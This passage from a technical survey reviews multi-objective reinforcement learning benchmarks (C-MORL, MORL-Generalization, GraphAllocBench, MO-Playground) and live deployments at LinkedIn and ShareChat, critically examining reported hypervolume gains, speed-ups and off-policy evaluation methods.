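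Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on eight MO-Gymnasium tasks and two building-heating tasks from another library, SustainGym. C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten. The table shows six of these tasks. Each row has its own scale, and the number after ± is the variation between runs.

| Task | Objectives | Best rival | Rival's hypervolume | C-MORL's hypervolume | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
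| Hopper | 2 | Q-Pensieve | 1.26 ± 0.01 | 1.39 ± 0.01 | 10% |
| Hopper | 3 | MORL/D | 1.94 ± 0.05 | 2.29 ± 0.01 | 18% |
| Ant | 2 | GPI-LS | 3.10 ± 0.25 | 3.13 ± 0.20 | 1% |
| Minecart | 3 | GPI-LS | 6.05 ± 0.37 | 6.77 ± 0.88 | 12% |
| Fruit Tree | 6 | Envelope | 3.66 ± 0.23 | 3.67 ± 0.14 | 0.3% |
| Building heating | 9 | Q-Pensieve | 7.28 ± 0.57 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 9% |

Q-Pensieve reuses stored snapshots of its earlier value estimates, and MORL/D splits a task into many single-objective problems.

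C-MORL's leads on the two Hopper tasks are well outside the variation between runs, but its leads on two-objective Ant and Fruit Tree are far too small to be meaningful. The paper's headline claim of up to 35% more hypervolume seems too generous, because the largest lead over the best rival in its results is 18%, on three-objective Hopper. The 35% figure matches C-MORL's lead over GPI-LS on that task, but MORL/D scored higher than GPI-LS there.

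C-MORL also had the highest expected utility on nine of the ten tasks. On the tenth, Minecart, GPI-LS scored 0.229 and C-MORL 0.212, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. C-MORL had worse sparsity than some rivals on several tasks, including Lunar Lander, though Liu and colleagues say that in some cases the rival had found only a few similar policies.

This comparison was more even than the 2023 one because all algorithms trained for the same number of steps on a given task (500,000 for tasks with discrete actions and between 1.5 and 2.5 million for the others). But the results still depend on how long the algorithms train. When Liu and colleagues doubled C-MORL's training on two-objective Hopper to 3 million steps, its hypervolume rose from 1.39 to 1.45, a gain almost half the size of its lead over Q-Pensieve. The other algorithms might also have improved with more training,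 or if their settings had been tuned as carefully as C-MORL's creators tuned theirs.

The nine-objective building task gives a more practical reason to use C-MORL. It has separate rewards for energy cost, comfort and sudden changes in power use on each of three floors. C-MORL finished within the 100-hour limit, while PGMORL, GPI-LS and MORL/D all exceeded it. Liu and colleagues calculate that C-MORL's running time grows in proportion to the number of objectives if the number of policies it extends and the number of updates stay fixed. It is less clear whether those numbers can stay fixed as objectives are added.

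### Evolutionary algorithms on the same robots

*Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (Hernández and Santana, 2025) tested evolutionary algorithms on five of the library's simulated robots. These algorithms try out a population of networks, keep the better ones and vary them to produce the next generation, rather than calculating how to adjust a network after each mistake. In the standard setup, a population of 50 small networks evolved for 25 generations with five episodes per evaluation, or about 6,250 episodes per run.

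Five of the algorithms searched for a whole Pareto front, while the other three were single-objective algorithms that maximised the equally weighted sum of the objectives. On HalfCheetah, the first five ended with clearly higher hypervolumes. The best two were NSGA-II and SPEA2, which both favour non-dominated solutions in uncrowded parts of the front. But on Humanoid, two of the single-objective algorithms were among the top three.

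The best algorithm again depended on the metric. R-NSGA-II, a front-seeking algorithm, did best on HalfCheetah by generational distance, which measures how close the policies an algorithm found are to a reference front. NSGA-II and SPEA2 did best by inverted generational distance, which measures how close the reference front is to the policies found. An algorithm can do well on generational distance by finding a few good policies in one region, but it needs to cover the front to do well on inverted generational distance.

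The experimental setup also affected the rankings. On Hopper, SPEA2 led SMS-EMOA, which selects directly for hypervolume, by 0.818 to 0.773 in the standard setup. With a larger network, ten episodes per evaluation and 100 generations, SMS-EMOA led by 0.907 to 0.842. On the two-objective robots, the differences in hypervolume among the five front-seeking algorithms were not statistically significant, so many of these changes in rank may be noise.

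Hernández and Santana compared evolutionary algorithms only with one another. They also used tiny networks, with as few as four units in each hidden layer. The results therefore don't show whether a robotics team should choose SPEA2 over GPI-LS or C-MORL.

### Extensions and current state

The newest version in the Farama Foundation's release notes is 1.3.1, from October 2024. It corrected the documentation of version 1.3.0, which came out the same day and added updated simulated robots, including Ant, Humanoid, Walker and Swimmer. Hernández and Santana used the older "v4" robots in 2025, so even recent scores under the same robot name may come from different versions of that robot.

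Zhu, Dang and Grover introduced D4MORL in 2023. Felten and colleagues describe it as a set of datasets for testing offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can't try new actions. Offline learning matters where experimenting is expensive or dangerous, as it would be with a real dam.

*MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) extends MO-Gymnasium to multiple agents. It has 13 environments in which each agent receives its own reward vector, including board games, drones surrounding a target and drivers choosing routes. One wrapper merges the agents into a single decision-maker so that algorithms from MORL-Baselines can be used, and another merges each agent's objectives into one for use with ordinary multi-agent algorithms.

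In one experiment, 4,200 simulated drivers chose among three routes, with travel time and a toll as separate objectives. When all drivers considered only time, they crowded onto the same route and averaged 18 units of travel time. When they gave the toll at least half the weight, they spread out over the other two routes and averaged 15, because the toll reflected the congestion each driver caused.

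The drivers' weights were fixed before training. The problem is harder when agents have separate rewards and unknown preferences, because one agent's best set of trade-offs then depends on which policies the others choose. None of MOMAland's baseline algorithms can learn a range of trade-offs in that case, since the ones that learn a range assume that all the agents share one reward vector.

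## Harder benchmarks: changing environments, resource allocation and robot simulation

The MO-Gymnasium experiments trained and tested agents on the same version of each task. HalfCheetah, for example, always had the same weight and ran on the same floor. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Jayden Teoh, Pradeep Varakantham and Peter Vamplew, introduced a benchmark called MORL-Generalization to test how agents perform when such conditions change. The paper also introduced the normalised hypervolume generalisation ratio (NHGR).

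### One agent, many versions of a task

The benchmark has six tasks. Five adapt existing ones, and the sixth, LavaGrid, is a new maze in which the agent must visit three goals.

| Task | Objectives | What varies | Test versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landing, stability, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel | Gravity, wind, turbulence, engine power, starting position | 8 |
| Hopper | Speed, torso height, energy | Body masses, joint damping, floor friction | 6 |
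| HalfCheetah | Speed, energy | Body masses, floor friction | 5 |
| Humanoid | Speed, energy | Body masses, joint damping | 5 |
| Super Mario | Progress, coins, game score | Stage of the game | 8 |
| LavaGrid | Touching lava, time | Layout, and the value of each goal | 8 |

During training, the agent gets a new random version of the environment after every episode. On the robot tasks, it can't observe the friction or the masses, so it also receives its last two states and actions. For example, if a push moves the body less than usual, the floor may be slippery.

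Where possible, the test versions use values from the ends of the training ranges, so they mostly stay within what the agent trained on. The slippery Hopper, for example, has a floor friction of 0.1 instead of 1.0, and the "hard" one combines a very light foot and torso with a heavy leg and thigh. In Super Mario, only one of the eight test stages, 3-3, was missing from training.

Teoh and colleagues built the reference fronts for the NHGR scores by training specialist agents on each test version. A generalist with a score of 1 would match specialists trained only on that version. The table gives the average over five runs, with a dash where the researchers did not run the algorithm.

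| Task | PCN | CAPQL | PGMORL | Envelope | GPI-LS | GPI-PD | MORL/D | MORL/D, adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.28 | – | – | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hopper | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | – | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | – | 0.16 | – | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Humanoid | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.03 | – | 0.07 | – | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Super Mario | 0.04 | – | – | 0.08 | 0.12 | – | – | – |
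| LavaGrid | 0.03 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.02 | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |

No algorithm came close to the specialists on any task. GPI-LS did best on Lunar Lander and Super Mario but achieved almost nothing on Humanoid and LavaGrid. The two forms of MORL/D were the most consistent. GPI-PD, the strongest method on Minecart in 2023, is missing from four rows because its learned model of the environment failed on large state spaces. GPI-PD then generated no simulated experience, so it was equivalent to GPI-LS.

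Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. On HalfCheetah, the best score has a standard deviation of 0.13, as large as its lead over GPI-LS. The size of the shortfall also depends on the metric. On Super Mario, GPI-LS covered 12% of the specialists' normalised hypervolume but achieved 47% of their expected utility. On LavaGrid, MORL/D covered 37% of the hypervolume but achieved only 6% of the utility, though its average utility there was negative, so the 6% means little.

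Teoh and colleagues counted how often the LavaGrid agents visited each cell of one layout. A GPI-LS specialist took efficient routes under all three weightings tested. The MORL/D generalist wandered at random, and its path happened to cross the goals. So the best score on LavaGrid, 0.37, is probably due in large part to an agent that had not learned to navigate.

They also found negligible scores on Mario stage 3-3, which shares visual features with three training stages, and concluded that the agents had memorised particular stages. That may be right, but the agents also did badly on the stages they had practised, so they would have failed on a new one whether or not they had memorised anything.

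The released data come from runs totaling more than 1,700 days. Most experiments took one or two days, partly because the simulated physics runs on ordinary processors while the learning runs on a graphics processor, and moving data between them is slow. This limited tuning, so Teoh and colleagues searched only near settings that already worked on a single version of each task. Better settings might raise some of the scores.

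*BEAVER*, a benchmark for controlling buildings, works with the same software and varies building dynamics and climate, which a real operator would recognise. In its tests, C-MORL gave fairly steady results under four changes to the building's dynamics. Changes in climate were harder, and only the hot and humid climate, out of five tested, produced results comparable to those in the training environment.

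### Why generalists might fail

Teoh and colleagues suggest three ways current algorithms could go wrong when conditions vary. They infer these from how the algorithms work, and no experiment isolates any of them.

PGMORL, MORL/D and the GPI methods keep an archive of good policies during training, which can cause problems when the environment changes. The archive discards a policy when another policy's returns dominate it, which makes sense if both earned their returns under the same conditions. Suppose a sprinting policy earns (10, 10) on a dry floor, and a careful policy earns (3, 3) on ice, where the sprinting policy would earn only (1, 1). The archive drops the careful policy because its recorded returns are lower, although it is the better policy on ice. Over time, the archive fills up with policies for easy conditions.

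Another possible cause is the use of weighted sums. They are adequate when the aim is a good average across all versions and policies may randomise. Finding the whole front in every version may require policies that depend on the agent's history in complicated ways, and Teoh and colleagues suspect that weighted sums would miss some of these. They offer no proof and call for more research.

Non-linear utility causes a different problem, called value function interference. An agent whose user cares only about the smaller of two returns has no reason to prefer (10, 0) to (0, 10). If it gets each half the time, it estimates the value of the state before that choice as (5, 5), which looks better than either actual outcome. Hidden conditions make this more likely, because the same action produces different results on two floors, which makes the task look random to the agent. A weighted sum avoids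 the interference but may bring back the earlier problem.

### Is a scalar reward the problem?

Teoh and colleagues also claim that their results expose a limit of scalar rewards. The evidence comes mainly from Hopper, whose usual single reward is

$$1.5\,v + 0.001\,c + h,$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $c$ is the energy penalty and $h$ is a bonus for not falling. They trained SAC, a standard single-objective algorithm, on this reward across the varied versions of the robot. They then took policies from the MORL agents' fronts, scored them by the same formula and kept the highest score in each test version. SAC got as many attempts as there were MORL policies, and they kept its best result too.

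Several MORL algorithms beat SAC by large margins on all six versions of Hopper. Some of them build on SAC and use code from the same library, so a weaker underlying algorithm doesn't explain the gap. The best MORL policies leaned forward on the normal floor and stayed upright on the slippery one, while SAC learned one way of moving and fell in bad conditions. On the other tasks, the leading MORL algorithms beat or roughly matched SAC.

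This is good evidence that learning a variety of behaviours helps, but weaker evidence against scalar rewards. The MORL agents received a separate reward for torso height, which seems useful on a slippery floor and is missing from SAC's reward. SAC might have done better with a height bonus added. The comparison also selected the best MORL policy after testing them all in each version, whereas a robot on an unfamiliar floor would first have to find the right policy, perhaps by trial and error.

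A more basic objection is that the scalar reward formula can express the goal. Teoh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent can infer the hidden conditions from what it observes. In principle, one policy could recognise a slippery floor, change its gait and maximise the scalar reward on every version. SAC's failure to find that policy shows that learning it is hard, and separate objectives may well make it easier.

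### GraphAllocBench: dividing a city's resources

GraphAllocBench, by Jiang and colleagues, tests preference-conditioned policies on 19 problems about allocating resources in an imaginary city. Researchers can choose the shape of the Pareto front by writing the objectives themselves, whereas in Hopper the robot's physics determines the trade-offs.

The city has resources, such as food, water and labour, and demands that use them. Suppose a food bank needs food and labour, a clinic needs water and labour, and the city starts with ten units of each resource. At each step, the agent picks a demand and chooses whether to add a unit of production, remove one or do nothing. Adding a unit at the food bank takes one unit of food and one of labour from the unallocated pile, and removing it puts them back. The two services share the ten units of labour, so together they can produce at most ten units.

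The agent sees the current allocation and the user's weights, and after each step it receives one reward per objective, calculated from the production levels. In the easiest problem, the two objectives are essentially

$$J_0 = 10\log(P_0 + 1), \qquad J_1 = 10\log(P_1 + 1),$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the amounts produced for the two demands. If the resources allow ten units in total, giving everything to one demand yields about (24, 0), while an even split yields about (17.9, 17.9). Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so compromises are attractive and the front is smooth and convex.

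The other problems lack these simplifications. Some have objectives that jump or oscillate, some have five demands, and some have five objectives. In others, different demands need different resources. Three large problems have 100 demands and 100 resources.

Objectives with a threshold are difficult because any effort that falls short of it is wasted. If the reward is $\max(0, P-5)$, the first five units of $P$ earn nothing. The best policies either go well past five or stay at zero, but an agent whose behavior changes smoothly with the weights may stop at three, taking resources from the other objective for no gain. Jiang and colleagues saw many such outcomes on problem 1c, where no method covered more than 28% of the ideal hypervolume on average.

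### High hypervolume with unreliable policies

Jiang and colleagues tested four methods on the 16 smaller problems: PD-MORL, Envelope, Pareto Set Learning (PSL) and their own method, PCPL-PPO. PSL had the highest hypervolume on ten of the problems. Jiang and colleagues also measured the proportion of non-dominated solutions (PNDS) and the ordering score, which is about 0.5 for a network that responds to the weights at random. The table shows some of the clearest disagreements among these measures, with values averaged over five runs.

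| Problem | Method | Share of ideal hypervolume | PNDS | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | PSL | 0.994 | 0.221 | 0.982 |
| 5b | PCPL-PPO | 0.966 | 0.209 | 0.922 |
| 5c | PSL | 0.924 | 0.266 | 0.647 |
| 5c | PCPL-PPO | 0.898 | 0.859 | 0.916 |
| 3b | PD-MORL | 0.013 | 0.627 | 0.838 |

On problem 4a, PSL has almost perfect hypervolume and responds to the weights in the right direction, but 78% of the weightings give an outcome dominated by another in the set. On 5c, PSL's hypervolume is slightly higher than PCPL-PPO's, but 73% of its outcomes are dominated and its response to the weights is not much better than random. A user who gets one answer per request would be much better off with PCPL-PPO.

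PNDS counts dominated outcomes without measuring how much worse they are, so a user might barely notice some of them. A team with a small problem could also work around the fault by running the network on a grid of weights in advance, discarding the dominated outcomes and letting users choose from the rest. This takes much more computation with more objectives.

The opposite happens on problem 3b, where PD-MORL covers only about 1% of the ideal hypervolume, although most of its outcomes are non-dominated and it responds sensibly to the weights.

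On the three large problems, Jiang and colleagues compared a standard network with two graph neural networks, which process the links between demands and resources instead of one long list of numbers. The graph networks had much higher hypervolumes but lower ordering scores. On problem 6a, the better graph network had a hypervolume of 14.2 million, against 3.6 million for the standard network, and an ordering score of 0.67, against 0.86. On 6c, the hypervolumes were 33.7 million and 7.9 million, and the ordering scores were 0.54 and 0.82. PNDS was no higher than 0.20 for any of the networks.

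A fourfold lead in hypervolume sounds enormous, but these problems have five objectives and measure hypervolume from zero. Multiplying every return by 1.34 is enough to multiply the hypervolume by

$$1.34^5 \approx 4.3,$$

which is the size of the lead on 6c. The improvement might therefore amount to about a third more of each objective. Whether that makes up for a network that hardly follows the user's weights depends on why the user wanted a preference-conditioned policy in the first place.

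The number of objectives does not seem to be the main difficulty. In a separate test where each objective depended on its own demand and always rose with production, the ordering score was still 0.89 with 20 objectives. Jiang and colleagues caution that results on the hardest problems varied a lot between runs, so each method's win count is only a rough guide.

GraphAllocBench is more flexible than a grid game and, like real city budgets and supply chains, involves scarce shared resources. Its objectives, though, are designed to be mathematically difficult. One objective in problem 1b includes the term $3\sin(3P_0)$, so its value rises and falls as production increases, and no public service behaves like that. The simulated city also has no uncertainty, which Jiang and colleagues leave for future versions. On the smaller problems, they found the ideal front by listing every possible allocation,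 so a planner with such a problem would not need reinforcement learning.

### MO-Playground: thousands of simulated robots

Long training times limit what researchers can try, as the tuning of MORL-Generalization's baselines showed. Researchers in single-objective robotics had already dealt with much of this problem by running thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor (GPU). *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) brings the same approach to MORL with a set of robot tasks and an algorithm called MORLAX.

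MORLAX uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network. It takes the user's weights on the objectives and produces a complete policy for them. The policy can stay small because it only has to handle one set of weights. A second hypernetwork produces the critics, which estimate future returns for each objective.

Each round of training begins by drawing several random weightings and generating a policy for each. If there are 2,000 simulated robots and eight weightings, 250 robots follow each policy. Janwani and colleagues found that a few large groups often worked better than thousands of different weightings, probably because averaging over many robots gives steadier updates. They also recommend reserving one group per objective for the case where only that objective counts. With all the weight on energy efficiency, for example, a robot can learn to stand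 still.

After the robots have moved for a while, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage for each objective, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. It then sums these estimates using the group's weights and makes actions with a positive total more likely under those weights. Since the groups share one hypernetwork, what it learns from one weighting can help with others. MORLAX can only find convex fronts, which is the usual limitation of a weighted sum and one that Janwani and colleagues acknowledge.

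### What the speed-ups compare

MORLAX was 26 to 271 times as fast as HYPER-MORL, an earlier hypernetwork method that simulates its robots on CPUs. Janwani and colleagues also compared MORLAX with AMOR, which uses a GPU and feeds the weights into a single policy network. For each robot, they took the lowest final hypervolume among the three methods and measured how long each method took to reach it. The last column below instead compares how long MORLAX and HYPER-MORL took to reach their own best hypervolumes.

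| Robot | MORLAX, seconds | AMOR, seconds | HYPER-MORL, seconds | Speed-up over HYPER-MORL | Speed-up to own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 144 | 54 | 4,955 | 34 | 14 |
| Walker | 143 | 1,420 | 4,454 | 31 | 16 |
| Ant | 506 | 1,772 | 13,339 | 26 | 12 |
| Hopper | 53 | 1,013 | 12,728 | 239 | 7 |
| Humanoid | 92 | 1,365 | 25,050 | 271 | 13 |

Much of this comparison is like for like, because all three methods ran the same tasks on the same desktop computer, with similar numbers of learnable parameters and the same target. Someone with that computer could expect to save hours by choosing MORLAX over HYPER-MORL. However, the published times don't show how much they varied between runs.

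The largest speed-ups come from easy targets. On Humanoid, MORLAX's final hypervolume was more than seven times HYPER-MORL's, so the 271-fold figure compares how long the two methods took to reach a poor result, which was HYPER-MORL's best. When each method is timed to its own best result, MORLAX is between 7 and 16 times faster. This measure somewhat understates MORLAX's advantage, because MORLAX kept training to reach a better front on every robot, but it suggests that a gain of hundreds of times is unusual.

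The figures also combine the effects of faster hardware and a different algorithm. Janwani and colleagues separate the two only for Cheetah, where MORLAX simulated 82,972 steps per second and HYPER-MORL 3,631. Faster simulation accounts for a factor of 22.8, which multiplies with a factor of about 1.5 from changes to the algorithm to give the total speedup of 34.4. Most of the gain on Cheetah comes from using the GPU, so a computer with a different balance of CPU and GPU power would give a different ratio.

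AMOR is the better comparison for judging the algorithm because, like MORLAX, it simulates on a GPU. MORLAX was 3.5 to 19 times as fast as AMOR on four robots, but AMOR was almost three times as fast on Cheetah. Janwani and colleagues attribute the Cheetah result to the robot's simple objectives and stable body, and argue that MORLAX is better suited to harder problems.

### A simulated humanoid

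The five robots in the table come from updated versions of familiar test tasks, which add speed more than realism. BRUCE, a humanoid robot that exists as a physical machine, is a more realistic example. Janwani and colleagues used a detailed simulation of it, with 16 powered joints and randomly varied physical conditions. They trained the simulated robot on six objectives: following the commanded movement, following the planned joint positions, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly.

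Training took about two hours and 11 minutes. The paper compares this with five days for AMOR in earlier work, though AMOR had a different task and robot, and seven objectives. Training produced a wide range of walking styles. In one comparison, a policy that swung its arms walked faster and more efficiently than one that held them rigid, which suggests the simulation captures something useful about walking. Some of the variety is by design, since swinging the arms and holding them rigid are opposites.

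Janwani and colleagues did not run any of these policies on a physical robot. The new work borrows its structure and randomised conditions from NaviGait, an earlier single-objective controller that did succeed on a real robot. That success is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new policies would keep BRUCE upright, because they command the joints directly, whereas NaviGait corrected planned motions.

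### Random weights and real preferences

None of the experiments used preferences collected from people. Apart from MORLAX's reserved extremes, the weights came from random draws or an even grid. This is a sensible way to check that a method covers all possible weights, but it can't show whether people could express their preferences as weights or would like the resulting behaviour.

The Hopper experiment suggests that choosing weights could be difficult even for someone with a clear goal. The goal was always the same scalar reward, but the weight on speed that scored highest was 0.84 on the normal robot, 0.52 on the slippery floor and 0.30 in the "hard" version. To get the best score, an operator would need to know how much to change the weights whenever the floor changed.

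A user might want the BRUCE robot to walk naturally, but MORLAX needs every objective expressed mathematically before training starts. Janwani and colleagues give naturalness as an example of an objective that is hard to express this way. They propose involving people in learning the rewards as future work, with leg exoskeletons as one possible use.

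## Notifications and short-video feeds: systems tested on live users

Social network companies can run live tests on millions of real users, rather than on simulated robots like those in the benchmarks. Between 2022 and 2026, LinkedIn, ShareChat and Pinterest published papers with live tests of systems that balance several objectives. Most of the measured effects are below 1%, but with so many users, even small changes are measurable and worth money.

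### Sending or holding a notification

*Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn system in which an agent decides whether to send or hold back each candidate notification, such as one about a new job post. LinkedIn drops time-sensitive notifications that the agent holds back, but it can return less urgent ones to a queue for a later decision. The state includes the number of notifications the user received over the past week, the time of their last visit and the count on the app's icon.

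These decisions suit reinforcement learning because they affect one another. A user may visit hours or days after a notification, and several earlier ones may have contributed to the visit. Sending whatever is most likely to get an immediate click can also tire users.

LinkedIn wants more visits and more clicks without sending too many messages. The agent's reward at each decision is

$$r = w_s \cdot \text{visits} + w_c \cdot \text{predicted chance of a click} - w_v \cdot \text{sent},$$

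where "visits" counts the user's visits before the next decision and "sent" is 1 if the agent sends the notification and 0 if it doesn't. The click term is zero when nothing is sent.

Suppose the weights are 1 for visits, 0.5 for clicks and 0.1 for interruptions, and a notification has a 10% chance of a click. Sending it adds 0.05 for the click and subtracts 0.1 for the interruption, so it is worth sending only if it raises expected visits by more than 0.05. The agent also counts later rewards, which it discounts by elapsed time because notifications arrive at irregular intervals.

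Prabhakar and colleagues call their method multi-objective reinforcement learning, but it uses weights to combine the objectives into a single reward before training. The engineers train policies with several sets of weights and pick one policy. Changing the balance between objectives then requires switching to another policy.

### Learning from logs

LinkedIn trained the agent on a week of logs from a small share of users, for whom an earlier policy had made the decisions with some random choices mixed in. The company did not let the agent experiment on users as it learned, because a half-trained policy might flood them with messages.

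Ordinary Q-learning often does badly when it learns only from logs, because the action with the highest estimated value may be one that rarely appears in the logs and whose estimate is too high by chance. The agent can't try that action and correct the estimate, as it could if it were learning on live users.

Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty for high values that the logs don't support. For a given state, the penalty is

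$$\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \text{average } Q(s,a) \text{ over the logged actions}.$$

Suppose the earlier policy always held notifications back in some situation, and the agent values holding at 1 and sending at 3. The penalty is then $\log(e^1 + e^3) - 1 \approx 2.13$. Lowering the value of sending to 1 reduces the penalty to 0.69. Training therefore lowers the value of the untested action unless rewards in similar situations strongly support a higher one.

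Prabhakar and colleagues tested the system with and without the penalty against LinkedIn's existing method. That method used supervised learning to predict how sending a notification would affect visits and clicks, and sent it if a weighted sum of the two predictions exceeded a threshold.

| Metric | Q-learning without the penalty | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions (visits) | No significant change | +0.24% |
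| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click-through rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

Without the penalty, the agent sent more notifications, but users clicked on a smaller share of them. Multiplying the changes in volume and click-through rate suggests that total clicks fell by about 0.7%, compared with a rise of about 0.5% for conservative Q-learning. LinkedIn then put the conservative version into production for all users.

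The existing method also weighed several objectives, so the test provides little evidence on whether multiple objectives are better than one. It mainly compares two ways of pursuing the same objectives, planning over a sequence of notifications and relying on predictions and a tuned threshold.

A second live test compared a policy rewarded for users' actual visits with one rewarded for the number of visits that a supervised model predicted. The policy trained on predictions produced 0.35% more sessions and a 2.37% higher click-through rate with 1.44% fewer notifications. Weekly active users did not change. Predictions probably worked better because people visit LinkedIn for many reasons unrelated to notifications, which makes actual visits a noisy signal. The predictions may be biased, but they vary less. These gains are relative to another reinforcement-learning policy, so they can't simply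 be added to those in the table.

### How many ads to show

The conflict was sharper at ShareChat, an Indian social media app with content in 18 regional languages, where more advertising brings in revenue but drives users away. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (Sagtani, Jhawar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that decides how many ads to put in each batch of posts, and where.

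The designers merged the objectives in two stages. First, they built a satisfaction score from signals such as likes, video plays and users leaving the app. They chose the weights that made this score correlate most strongly with whether users came back the next day. Ending a session after an ad got a weight of −1.23, for example, and playing a video got 0.62. They built an advertising score in the same way from ad views, clicks and app installations, using revenue as the target. The second stage combined the two scores into one reward:

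$$R = \beta \cdot \text{satisfaction} + (1-\beta) \cdot \text{advertising}.$$

Suppose one more ad would lower a user's satisfaction score by 0.1 and raise the advertising score by 0.3. With $\beta = 0.7$, the reward changes by $-0.07 + 0.09 = +0.02$, so the system shows the ad. With $\beta = 0.8$, the reward changes by $-0.08 + 0.06 = -0.02$, so the system leaves the ad out, though it might still show one to a user who minds ads less. A policy trained with $\beta = 1$ showed no ads, and one trained with $\beta = 0$ always put ads in the second and sixth positions.

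Sagtani and colleagues tested three values of $\beta$ for two weeks on about 5 million daily active users. The control group already had a personalised policy, which adjusted the number of ads according to a "fatigue score", a measure of how inactive a user has become. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| β | Next-day return | Time spent | Likes, shares and downloads | Ad clicks | Ad revenue |
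|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.01%* | −0.01%* | −0.24% | +1.91% | +1.65% |
| 0.8 | +0.04%* | +0.14% | −0.09%* | +2.05% | +1.45% |
| 0.9 | +0.08% | +0.22% | −0.02%* | +0.52% | +0.20% |

They rejected the first variant as unsuitable for the platform because it favoured ads to the detriment of users. ShareChat put the second into production for all traffic, on a platform with 180 million monthly active users. The third scored better on every user satisfaction measure in the table but raised revenue only about a seventh as much. The choice between the second and third depends on how much ShareChat values satisfaction relative to money, which no statistical test can determine.

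Each value of $\beta$ required its own trained policy. ShareChat could switch between policies it had already trained, but would have had to train a new one to use $\beta = 0.85$.

### Estimating a new policy's results from old logs

Live tests are slow and expose real people to bad policies. Companies therefore screen candidates first with off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would have done from the results of an old one. If $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the old policy took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the new one would, the basic estimate from $N$ logged decisions is

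$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i.$$

If the old policy held back 10% of notifications in some situation and the new one would hold back all of them, each logged hold counts ten times and each logged send counts zero. The method requires some randomness in the old policy's choices, because the logs contain no data on actions that policy never took.

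Evaluating a whole sequence of decisions is much harder, because the ratios for the individual decisions have to be multiplied together. If 20 decisions were made by tossing a coin, only about one logged sequence in a million ($2^{20}$) would match the choices of a given deterministic policy. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore corrected only for the current decision and ignored the earlier ones. This makes the estimate far less noisy but introduces bias, because a user who received five notifications under the old policy might have received only two under the new one, and so have been in a different state.

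Across six policies, the squared correlation between the estimates and live results was 0.94 for notification volume, 0.90 for sessions, 0.82 for click-through rate and 0.68 for weekly active users. The estimates were consistently too high, so they were useful for ranking policies but not for predicting the size of a gain.

ShareChat's one-step decisions avoid the problem with sequences. Its engineers collected logs while placing ads uniformly at random, then compared three ways of using those logs. The direct method trains a model to predict the reward of every action and uses its predictions without correction. Inverse propensity weighting uses the formula above. The doubly robust method starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted logs to correct their errors.

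Suppose there are five equally likely placements, the model predicts a reward of 0.5 for the one the new policy would choose, and the true reward is always 0.8. When the logs contain that placement, the corrected estimate is $0.5 + 5 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 2$. The other four-fifths of the time, it stays at 0.5. The average is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8,$$

which is right even though the model was wrong. The estimate is also right on average if the model is accurate but the recorded probabilities are wrong, hence the name. In Sagtani and colleagues' offline comparison, policies trained with the direct method offered worse trade-offs than those trained with either of the other two. All three policies in the live test used the doubly robust method.

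### Learning the weights themselves

People still set $\beta$ by judgement in ShareChat's ad system. Researchers there later studied whether they could find the right weights from logs. Many feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, and Twitter published the weights it used. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) notes that Spotify has used a different formula, meant to be fair to both listeners and artists.

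Their own system predicts nine behaviours for each video, including likes, shares and the end of a session. If $f_k(u,i)$ is the prediction of behaviour $k$ for user $u$ and video $i$, the ranking score is

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_{k} a_k\, f_k(u,i).$$

The policy chooses the weights $a_k$ as its action. The reward is a single long-term target, such as user retention or platform growth, that Jeunen and colleagues call the North Star. The individual behaviours matter only as far as they help reach that target.

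To collect data, the team randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks. Off-policy evaluation was difficult because weights, unlike the short list of placements in ShareChat's ad system, can take any value, so practically no logged user had exactly the weights a new policy would use. Jeunen and colleagues instead used results from users with similar weights, giving closer matches more influence. If "similar" is defined too narrowly, there are too few users for a reliable estimate, but a wide definition includes people who saw quite different rankings.

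A large dataset can also contain surprisingly little information about a new policy. If one of 1,000 users carries half the total weight in the estimate and the rest share the other half equally, a standard formula gives an effective sample size of about 4:

$$\frac{1}{0.5^2 + 999 \times (0.5/999)^2} \approx 4.$$

Ordinary confidence intervals are then much too narrow. Jeunen and colleagues widened theirs according to the effective sample size, and trained the policy to maximise the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate. This discourages the policy from choosing weights that look good only because of a few lucky users. In simulations, the best version of their correction needed up to 60 times less data on average before its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

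They also advise against drawing each weight uniformly from a range around its current value. With eight weights, the chance that all of them fall within the central 80% of their ranges is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. Most of the data would therefore come from rankings with at least one fairly extreme weight, but the company is probably more interested in modest changes. A normal distribution puts more of the data near the current weights.

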